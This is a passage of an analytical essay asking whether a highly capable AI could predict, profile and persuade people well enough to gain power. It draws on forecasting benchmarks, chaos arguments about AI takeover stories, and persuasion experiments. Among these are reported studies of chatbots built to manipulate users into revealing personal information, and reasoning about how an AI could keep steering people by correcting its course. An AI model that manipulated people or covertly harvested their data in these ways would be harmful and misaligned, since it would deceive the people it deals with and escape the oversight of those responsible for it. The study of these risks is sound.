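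The interviews include examples of irreducible error. A girl the paper calls Bella had a happy childhood until after the last survey, when her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. The algorithm predicted that a boy called Charles would have an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. In the term that counted, he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. After his mother moved him back upstairs, his grades recovered.

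The data also left out other relevant facts from before age nine. Lola did better than predicted partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but that answer didn't convey the physical fights and police visits at home.

A superagent could help with several of these cases. If it could see a household's internet traffic, it would know about the video games. With enough families to learn from, it could also reduce the learning error, which was probably large because there were six times as many variables as children. But asking more questions also makes learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes/no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so most children would have no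 exact match to learn from.

No one could have predicted from the record of Bella's first nine years that her father would die. An observer who kept watching would have learned of his death when it happened and could have revised the prediction then. Continued observation therefore helps by shortening the forecast from six years to a few months.

The 40 interviews cannot show how much of the error was irreducible, because Lundberg and colleagues chose families they expected to be informative, not a random sample. But weak predictions are common elsewhere. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an attempt to use core social and demographic facts to predict the age at which individual Americans died. The best algorithm explained 1.3 per cent of the variance, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, even for people who had died young or very old.

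One possible exception is a study of Britons born in 1958, *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, which bases the claim in its title on having models read essays. Free text may therefore hold information that survey answers miss. Still, a model can match experts without being accurate, since experts may also be poor at this. The paper also cautions that schooling has changed a great deal since that generation grew up.

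### Why a home town is easier than a school report

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Staab and colleagues counted only attributes for which a human had found a clue, and the agent that searched for Hacker News users could decline to answer. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict every child's grade, even when the data contained nothing useful about that child. If they could have chosen the fifty easiest children, their results would surely have looked better. An actor looking for any vulnerable target can choose the easy cases, but an actor that needs to understand one particular minister can't.

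The rest of the difference is real, and the log-odds from the previous section help to explain it. To be 90 per cent sure which of 89,000 accounts belongs to a given person, a program needs about 13.6 nats of evidence. If each clue were as weak as the leaker's late logins, which gave 0.0166 nats each on average, it would need more than 800 independent clues. But a detail that fits only one user in a thousand, such as an unusual employer, gives 6.9 nats, so two independent details of this kind would be enough. Text is full of such details. The hook turn alone is nearly enough to establish location. Many of the successes therefore come from finding a few strong clues in a mass of irrelevant text, and the film study is the clearest case of success with weak ones.

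A fixed fact also keeps producing evidence. Someone who lives in Melbourne mentions its weather, football and trams for years, and all of these point to the same city. A guess can then be checked, for example by looking for a real person who fits. A school grade that someone will get in six years has left no traces yet, and the causes that exist now may or may not lead to it.

A fact about the present can be harder to infer than future behaviour. Income was the attribute GPT-4 inferred least accurately, and Facebook Likes predict it only moderately well. People on very different incomes watch the same films and make the same jokes, so each trace is only weak evidence of income. Some future behaviour is easy to predict because it repeats. A person who has taken the 8.10 train every weekday for three years will probably take it tomorrow.

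The information a superagent could easily gather from existing traces is mostly about who people are, where they live, what they do and what they tend to talk about. That would help it decide whom to approach and how. It would learn much less about whether they will agree, unless it asked them questions.

### Can current models do the combining?

The successes above required a model to spot clues. Mariven's Deduction also requires it to combine clues that are uninformative on their own, and two groups of researchers have tested that ability more directly.

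Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact from the hints that remain after a developer deletes it from the training data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on thousands of statements about the distance between a place called "City 50337" and known cities, each at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The distances contained some random error, and no statement named the hidden city, which was Paris. When asked what City 50337 was, without the distances in its prompt or a chance to reason in writing, the model gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average over five such cities.

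A distance is a fairly strong clue, since three accurate ones fix a point on a map. Treutlein and colleagues also ran an experiment with much weaker clues, the results of coin flips. They trained some models on a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and others on one that does so 80 per cent of the time. Heads is only 1.14 times as likely with the more biased coin, and an average flip gives about 0.026 nats of evidence, not much more than the leaker's signals. Telling the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers about the bias were often wrong, but the researchers could tell from the probabilities the models assigned which coin each had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

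So the models had learned a faint statistical pattern that nobody had pointed out, although simple arithmetic would have measured it more accurately. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and thought in 2024 that models were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both.

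A superagent would more often have the evidence in front of it, as a large collection of messages to read. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of reading. Half of the test uses short items, such as text messages or film reviews, each with a date and a user's name. One question might be how many messages are spam, and another whether complaints became more frequent after a certain day. Each item is easy to judge, but the answer depends on nearly all of them. The other half uses transcripts of a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours at a time, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand.

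The table gives scores out of 100. A count that is off by one gets 75 per cent of the credit. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and 128,000 tokens is about the length of a novel.

| Model | Short items, 8,000 tokens | Short items, 128,000 tokens | Transcripts, 55,000 tokens | Transcripts, 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
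| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 23 | 46 | 25 |

Every model got worse as the number of items grew, more from losing track of the items than from misreading them. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each item, four models they tested improved by only 1 to 11 points.

Some of the failures seem to come from a lack of persistence. Given 256,000 tokens of short items, Gemini 3 Pro left 45 per cent of the questions unanswered because it used up its allowance for reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of the questions at that length, often describing the task as impossible, and got about half of those right. Its predecessor GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent of them right. A superagent in Mariven's sense would have to be good at this kind of dull, thorough work.

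The strongest models in the table date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores understate what the best systems could do now. The scores are also for a model working alone on one long text. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could instead have a model label each short item separately, then add up the labels with ordinary code. Transcripts are harder to divide, because a remark may refer to something that happened an hour earlier. When Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search the transcripts and run code for up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it just read them.

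Mariven expects superagents to consist of models inside software that divides the work, and Lermen and colleagues' study of pseudonyms shows how much such software can do. A model summarised each of 89,000 accounts separately, a standard similarity search narrowed the summaries to 100, and reasoning models then compared those candidates. Every step was easy for the models of the time, and no model had to keep track of more than a hundred people.

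## How far ahead events can be predicted

Anyone who wants to gain power through a long plan has to foresee how people will react to each step, and how others will react to them. Many stories about superhuman AI assume that it could do this. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, retells a typical story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone with the next person. The consequences lead, step by step, to tiny factories that can kill everyone. The main objection to such plans is that small uncertainties grow too fast for anyone, however intelligent, to know where the change of tone would lead.

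### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) of AI Impacts uses a simplified pinball table to show how severe this can be. Three discs of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the discs for as long as possible.

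Suppose the ball is off course by a tiny distance d when it reaches a disc of radius R. It hits the curved edge at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R off its intended direction. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, it is off course by at least (2L/R) × d, which is 5d when L is 2.5R. Each later bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

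An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. After 12 bounces, an error of that size has grown by a factor of 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Placing the ball more precisely wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics would then make its velocity less certain.

Better instruments buy surprisingly little. If D is the largest error the player can tolerate, the number of bounces the player can predict is at most

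N = ln(D/d) / ln 5

If D is 2 centimetres, a player who places the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre can predict fewer than five bounces. A player with atomic precision, which is 100,000 times more precise, can predict fewer than twelve. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds about 1.4 bounces.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that a task has little headroom when success depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none because people already play it perfectly, while chess has a lot, as computers have shown. Predicting a pinball's next dozen bounces has little because even the best possible predictor would fail. Weather is also chaotic, and after about ten days simulations of it are less accurate than a guess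 based on past records for the same place.

They acknowledge that the long-run averages of a chaotic system, such as a place's climate, are often predictable, although in some systems the averages also drift unpredictably. They also say that it is hard to prove anything of this kind about the systems people care about most, which are messier than a pinball table. The calculation is therefore a proof about pinball and at most an analogy for predicting what a cabinet will decide next year.

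### Predicting a brain

The brain is the chaotic system that would matter most to a manipulator. Experiments have found chaotic behaviour in single neurons, in small networks of neurons and in sense organs, though each behaves non-chaotically in other conditions. AI Impacts estimates that such chaos typically amplifies errors in under a second. If the whole brain behaved this way, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original after about a second.

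This would rule out manipulating a person by trying thousands of sentences on a copy of them and then using the one that worked. AI Impacts expects the best available models of a person to be rules of thumb like those people already use on one another, and concludes that humans are probably less "hackable" than some fear. It suggests checking this by looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved, but had not done so.

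The argument is weaker than the pinball calculation in two ways. First, nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of its electrical activity. Second, a manipulator seldom needs to know which neurons will fire. A person's firing pattern may be unpredictable more than a second ahead, but the same person will still answer to the same name next year and probably vote for the same party. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable for reasons like these.

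A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without being able to predict anyone exactly. Another found the argument mildly reassuring, because if chaos in the mind means that an AI has to keep intervening to maintain its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to end that influence.

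### Plans that avoid chaos or correct for it

Good pinball players rarely try to predict a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper, and repeat. Heninger takes this as evidence of a limit, since even experts have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding such situations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly pointed out that a clever adviser asked to solve a problem would offer plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

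Humans have built power stations and run empires in a world full of chaotic systems, so chaos does not rule out effective planning. To show that a superagent could do no better than humans, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is, and chaos theory doesn't show that.

An actor can also correct its course as it goes, which is much easier than getting everything right at the start. If a player could nudge the pinball with perfect precision after every bounce, they would need to measure its position only to within 0.4 millimetres each time to keep the error under 2 millimetres indefinitely. Without nudges, an initial error the size of an atom would exceed 2 millimetres at the eleventh bounce.

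The same holds for plans with many steps. If each step of a 20-step plan has a 0.9 probability of success, the plan succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. Halving each step's failure rate through better prediction would raise this to 36 per cent. An actor that predicted no better but could notice each failure and retry once would succeed 82 per cent of the time, if the second attempt was as likely to work as the first.

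The chaos argument refutes the story in which the AI acts once, through a single change in tone of voice, and everything else follows. It is a much weaker objection to an AI that watches continuously, keeps several lines of effort open and adjusts them daily, which is closer to what Mariven describes.

To make corrections, however, the actor must keep its access to the people or systems it is steering, and every further intervention gives them another chance to notice it. Defenders make corrections too. Another LessWrong commenter argued that defenders who react quickly can cancel a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design, unless the intervention disables them.

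### Longer horizons, smaller advantages

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply the objection to strategy. They accept that AI will far outperform humans in many fields, and ask where its advantage would be largest. The work of engineers, doctors and programmers can be judged soon after it is finished, but a company's ten-year strategy takes years to judge and depends on very many people who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman argue that the error of any forecast grows the further ahead it looks, until it levels off at what a simple rule of thumb achieves, and that extra skill adds almost nothing beyond that point. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They argue more broadly that people assisted by AI could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals.

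They illustrate the levelling-off with a sketch, and a simple calculation produces the same shape. Suppose a government's popularity each month has a correlation of 0.9 with its popularity the month before, and nothing else helps to predict it. Someone who knows today's figure exactly can explain 81 per cent of the variance one month ahead, but only 8 per cent a year ahead. A rival whose estimate of today's figure has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth can explain 52 per cent and 5 per cent respectively, so the better observer's lead shrinks from 29 percentage points to 3.

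The better observer still explains over 50% more than its rival. AI Impacts makes this point about a remaining advantage in reply to Barak and Edelman, arguing that chaos reduces the marginal benefit of intelligence but not to zero, and that finding and applying good rules of thumb is itself a difficult skill.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people is a Swedish study in which Dal Bó and colleagues compared men's scores in army entrance tests with their later occupations. Barak and Edelman class mayors, members of parliament and chief executives as the jobs that require decisions over longer periods or about more people.

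| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
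| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. The table shows that they don't, but it provides much less evidence about diminishing returns.

The average score in a job reflects who gets into it, and doesn't show what a higher score does for someone already in it. Medical schools choose applicants largely by their marks, so doctors would score highly even if the extra points made none of them a better doctor. The scores of chief executives also count against the argument. Those at the largest firms deal with the most people, yet they score twice as far above the mean as those at the smallest firms and earn nearly three times as much.

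AI Impacts suggests that a trade-off with other qualities, such as charisma, would explain the figures equally well. If leadership depended equally on ten independent qualities, and firms always hired the best person in a thousand, the average leader would be only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, including intelligence, even though more of any quality would always help. Barak and Edelman think it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much they already pay them. They may be right, but companies can only choose among existing people.

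The occupations also span only 0.8 standard deviations of human ability. No one can extrapolate from that to an actor far outside the human range. A superagent in Mariven's sense would also differ from people mostly in ways that an army test doesn't measure, such as keeping track of thousands of matters at once.

### A prediction that AI would not beat trained forecasters

Political forecasting offers a more direct test, because anyone can compare forecasts with what happened. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.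 Narayanan and Kapoor think both areas involve so much chance that trained humans are already near the limit. This irreducible error also limited the predictions of children's school grades.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is imprecise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for small human failings such as poorly calibrated probabilities. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defended the essay's arguments about jobs and misuse but did not discuss forecasting. A critic had already written in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that both predictions had been falsified or soon would be.

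### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Programs generate its "dataset" questions from regularly updated data such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or give probabilities for them.

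The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores 0.04, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The published table converts this score to a Brier Index, on which 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who always put 80 per cent on the actual outcome would have an index of 80 per cent.

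The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. The later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

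Superforecasters still led AI on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment estimates that these scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which makes the AI's error about 50% larger. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

By July the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the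 superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions.

These results cover short horizons. A system appears in the main table 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and in the preliminary list after about ten days. The institute warns that the comparison with the 2024 forecasters becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching those forecasters than with outperforming them.

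Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams do better than individuals in controlled trials. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mostly about teams. Taking the median of many separate forecasts already improves accuracy, but probably by less than discussion would.

It is also unclear what the market questions measure, because forecasters see the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) compared the forecasters with those prices. Of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Their parity on these questions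 could mean that both are very good forecasters, or that both stay close to a good price.

In a small Financial Times test reported by Good Judgment, an AI system predicted American interest rate decisions as well as the market did, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market stayed in the low nineties. The cut happened, but being certain about one event improves the Brier score very little and shows little about skill.

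### The Metaculus tournaments

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months and included the price of crude oil and whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned points for having the predictions closest to the truth for longest. This rule rewards prompt updating, which is easier for a program than for a person who has other work.

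Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of those start-ups, calls such wins "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

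The same writer thinks AI's main advantage is thoroughness. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. In half an hour, such a system can do research that would take the writer a week. Mariven says people fail to do this kind of dull, complete collection of evidence. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. An actor could therefore buy thousands of AI forecasts for the price of one from superforecasters, though the AI forecasts might be no better.

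These results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Over horizons of weeks to a few months, AI has gone from clearly worse than superforecasters to roughly equal, but no one has shown it beating a well-run human team by a meaningful margin. If progress continues at anything like the recent pace, the prediction will fail soon.

### How much room is left

Whether AI forecasting will stop near the human level depends on how much of the future can be predicted. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training models to forecast, acknowledges that there is a limit to how well social systems can be predicted, and that nobody yet knows what it is.

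A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote suggests a low limit on how well events can be predicted. For sports results and films' box-office takings, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches uncertain, for example by capping teams' spending on players. Geopolitics has easier questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The markets in the sports study beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat such a guess by 0.13.

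Alexander then estimates the limit of AI forecasting by analogy, using an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50 per cent. If AI improved on the best forecasters as much as the markets of 2010 improved on simple models, it would on average put the event at 54 per cent. If it improved as much as computers have improved on human chess champions, it would put it at 62 per cent. He stresses that these are rough guesses. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent, but AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that he extrapolates too readily. An edge of 4 to 12 points would seldom decide a single venture, but it would add up to a large advantage for an actor that made thousands of separate decisions.

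Skilled forecasters can also predict events further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit of what could be predicted on those questions. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks that human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts over several years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

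Almost all of these contests ask what will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it does something. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and specialists he spoke to about a year later thought that AI was still behind the best humans at them. Even a good answer to a conditional question may mislead a planner. For example, crashes may be more common after one party wins because bad economic times help that party win, in which case helping it into office would not cause a crash. A planner can find out what its own actions cause by trying them on a small scale and watching the response.

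## Acting on a person to learn and to persuade

Statisticians use expected information gain to measure how much a probing action should teach the person who takes it. It equals the person's uncertainty about the hidden state before acting minus their average remaining uncertainty after the response. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

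Suppose a recruiter wants to hire an engineer who works elsewhere. The recruiter thinks the engineer is equally likely to care mainly about pay or mainly about interesting work, which is one bit of uncertainty. The engineer recently shared an article about salaries, as do 55 per cent of engineers who care mainly about pay and 45 per cent of the others. The recruiter is now 55 per cent sure that pay matters most, which reduces the uncertainty by about 0.007 bits, to 0.993 bits.

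The recruiter could instead send a short message that mentions the firm's salaries. If 80 per cent of pay-minded engineers reply and 20 per cent of the others do, the recruiter can be 80 per cent sure that an engineer who replies is pay-minded and that one who doesn't is not. Either way, 0.722 bits of uncertainty remain, so the message provides about 0.278 bits of information, some 38 times as much as the cue.

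With tests this strong, an investigator would also need far fewer signals to find a leaker. The investigator needed about 694 late logins and similar signals to go from odds of 1 to 1,000 to 99 per cent confidence. If a leaker responds to each test 80 per cent of the time and an innocent employee 20 per cent of the time, about 14 tests would be enough on average. The tests would have to be independent, though, and repeated messages to one person often aren't, because someone on holiday, for example, ignores all of them.

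*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to a game in which a player asks questions to identify a famous person. In the paper's example, the player already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, although the answer is almost as hard to guess. As with the buyer who tosses a coin, the answer would be nearly as uncertain even if the player knew who the man was.

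Language models play this game poorly on their own. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly considered people whom earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. Their program has a model list possible people, discards those that contradict the answers so far, proposes several questions and asks the one with the highest estimated information gain. This raised the success rate by 37 percentage points on average, and more than doubled it in over half of the set-ups they tried. As with the search for pseudonymous accounts, ordinary software around the model supplied much of the consistency it lacked.

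### One action with two purposes

The recruiter's message reveals something about the engineer and also affects what the engineer thinks of the recruiter. The Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this kind of problem in machines and named it dual control in 1960. An automatic controller often has to steer a system whose behavior is only partly known. Each command moves the system and also shows how it responds.

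Learning about a person and persuading them can conflict. If a ship is on course in an unfamiliar current, the helmsman can keep it there for now by leaving the rudder alone, but won't learn how strongly the rudder acts. Moving the rudder takes the ship slightly off course but provides information that will be useful when the wind changes.

The same conflict arises for the recruiter. Suppose the right pitch persuades an engineer 60 per cent of the time and the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. A recruiter who guesses succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and one who relies on the shared article succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time. Sending the message first raises the success rate to 50 per cent. But if the message annoys a quarter of engineers into refusing further contact, sending it works no better than relying on the article.

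Mariven's Experimentation depends on how often an actor can avoid the conflict between learning about a person and influencing them. When one action does both, the actor learns without giving up any influence. Otherwise, even a perfect planner has to give up some of one to get the other.

Finding the best compromise is also difficult because the value of an answer depends on everything the actor might do afterwards. With five possible messages and two possible responses at each step, a ten-step exchange has ten billion branches. Control engineers usually settle for approximations, and a superagent would have to do the same, though it could look further ahead than a person writing an email.

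Learning about someone is useful only if it changes what the actor does next. If both pitches persuaded 40 per cent of all engineers, the message would still yield 0.278 bits of information, but the recruiter would gain nothing from it. Experiments on persuasion can therefore count against the superagent argument even if experiments on drawing out information support it.

### Getting people to reveal things

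People tell chatbots a lot about themselves even when the chatbot makes no special effort to learn it. In the conversations that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses, users disclosed a location in 12.9 per cent of turns and health information in 11.7 per cent. Disclosure became more common and more varied as people kept using the service.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot is instructed to collect such details. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four kinds of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect anything. The direct ones asked openly for personal details, the helpful ones dealt with the user's request before asking, and the sympathetic ones also responded warmly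 to what the user had said. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and learned its real purpose afterwards.

The ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal details and got very few. The other three got significantly more, and the direct and helpful ones got the most. But many people lied to those two. The researchers checked some answers against the records of Prolific, the platform they had used to recruit participants. Of the 40 people they confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or the helpful chatbot, 4 to the sympathetic one and 3 to the ordinary one. Participants complained of discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and in none with the sympathetic one.

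This is an example of Feldbaum's conflict in conversation. The blunter chatbots collected more answers but lost some of the trust that made the answers reliable. The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer answers, but its users trusted it about as much as users of the ordinary chatbot trusted theirs, and were as unlikely to report lying.

Much of the effect came simply from asking, but a conversation worked better than a form. When Zhan and colleagues gave people a voluntary form and promised a more personal chat in return, 24 per cent disclosed something, compared with over 90 per cent of those who talked to one of the three inquisitive chatbots.

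The study counted the details people disclosed without weighing how useful they were. The most common were age, hobbies and country, which an actor could often infer from someone's existing posts. People disclosed their income and health less often, and income is also among the facts that models infer least accurately from text.

A smaller study, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots that adapted to each user while seeking one particular piece of information. It reports that they obtained it 73 per cent of the time on average. Manipulative chatbots in general obtained about three times as much of the targeted information as equally discreet ones that didn't manipulate users. Users did not notice, and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. The study had only 84 participants, spread over three models and three scenarios, so the exact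 figures are uncertain.

People also reveal things willingly when they have something to gain, and there is evidence of this from real hiring decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice AI. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews and were 12 per cent more likely to offer a job to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. Those hired after an AI interview were also more likely to stay in the job, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, which suggests that the extra offers were not mistakes.

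In written interviews, *Can AI interview?* (2026) found no significant difference between AI and human interviewers in how relevant or specific the answers were. The sample was small, so human interviewers could still be ahead by half a point on a five-point scale for specificity. Overall, AI interviewers seem to be about as good as human ones or somewhat better. Their larger advantage is that one firm can run thousands of them at once.

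### AI against trained persuaders

The most demanding test of AI persuasion so far comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

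The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let these debaters choose the topics. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

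| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | a further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
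| AI | instructions to argue with facts | about 12.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by about 4 points. None of the 275 humans had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive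 effect.

Accurate and inaccurate versions of these claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Those who talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

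These results show that AI can beat trained humans at persuading strangers in writing. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing a policy opinion, and donors could lose at most £1.

### Does knowing the person help?

For the superagent argument, the amount that personal information adds to persuasion matters more than the AI's lead over debaters.

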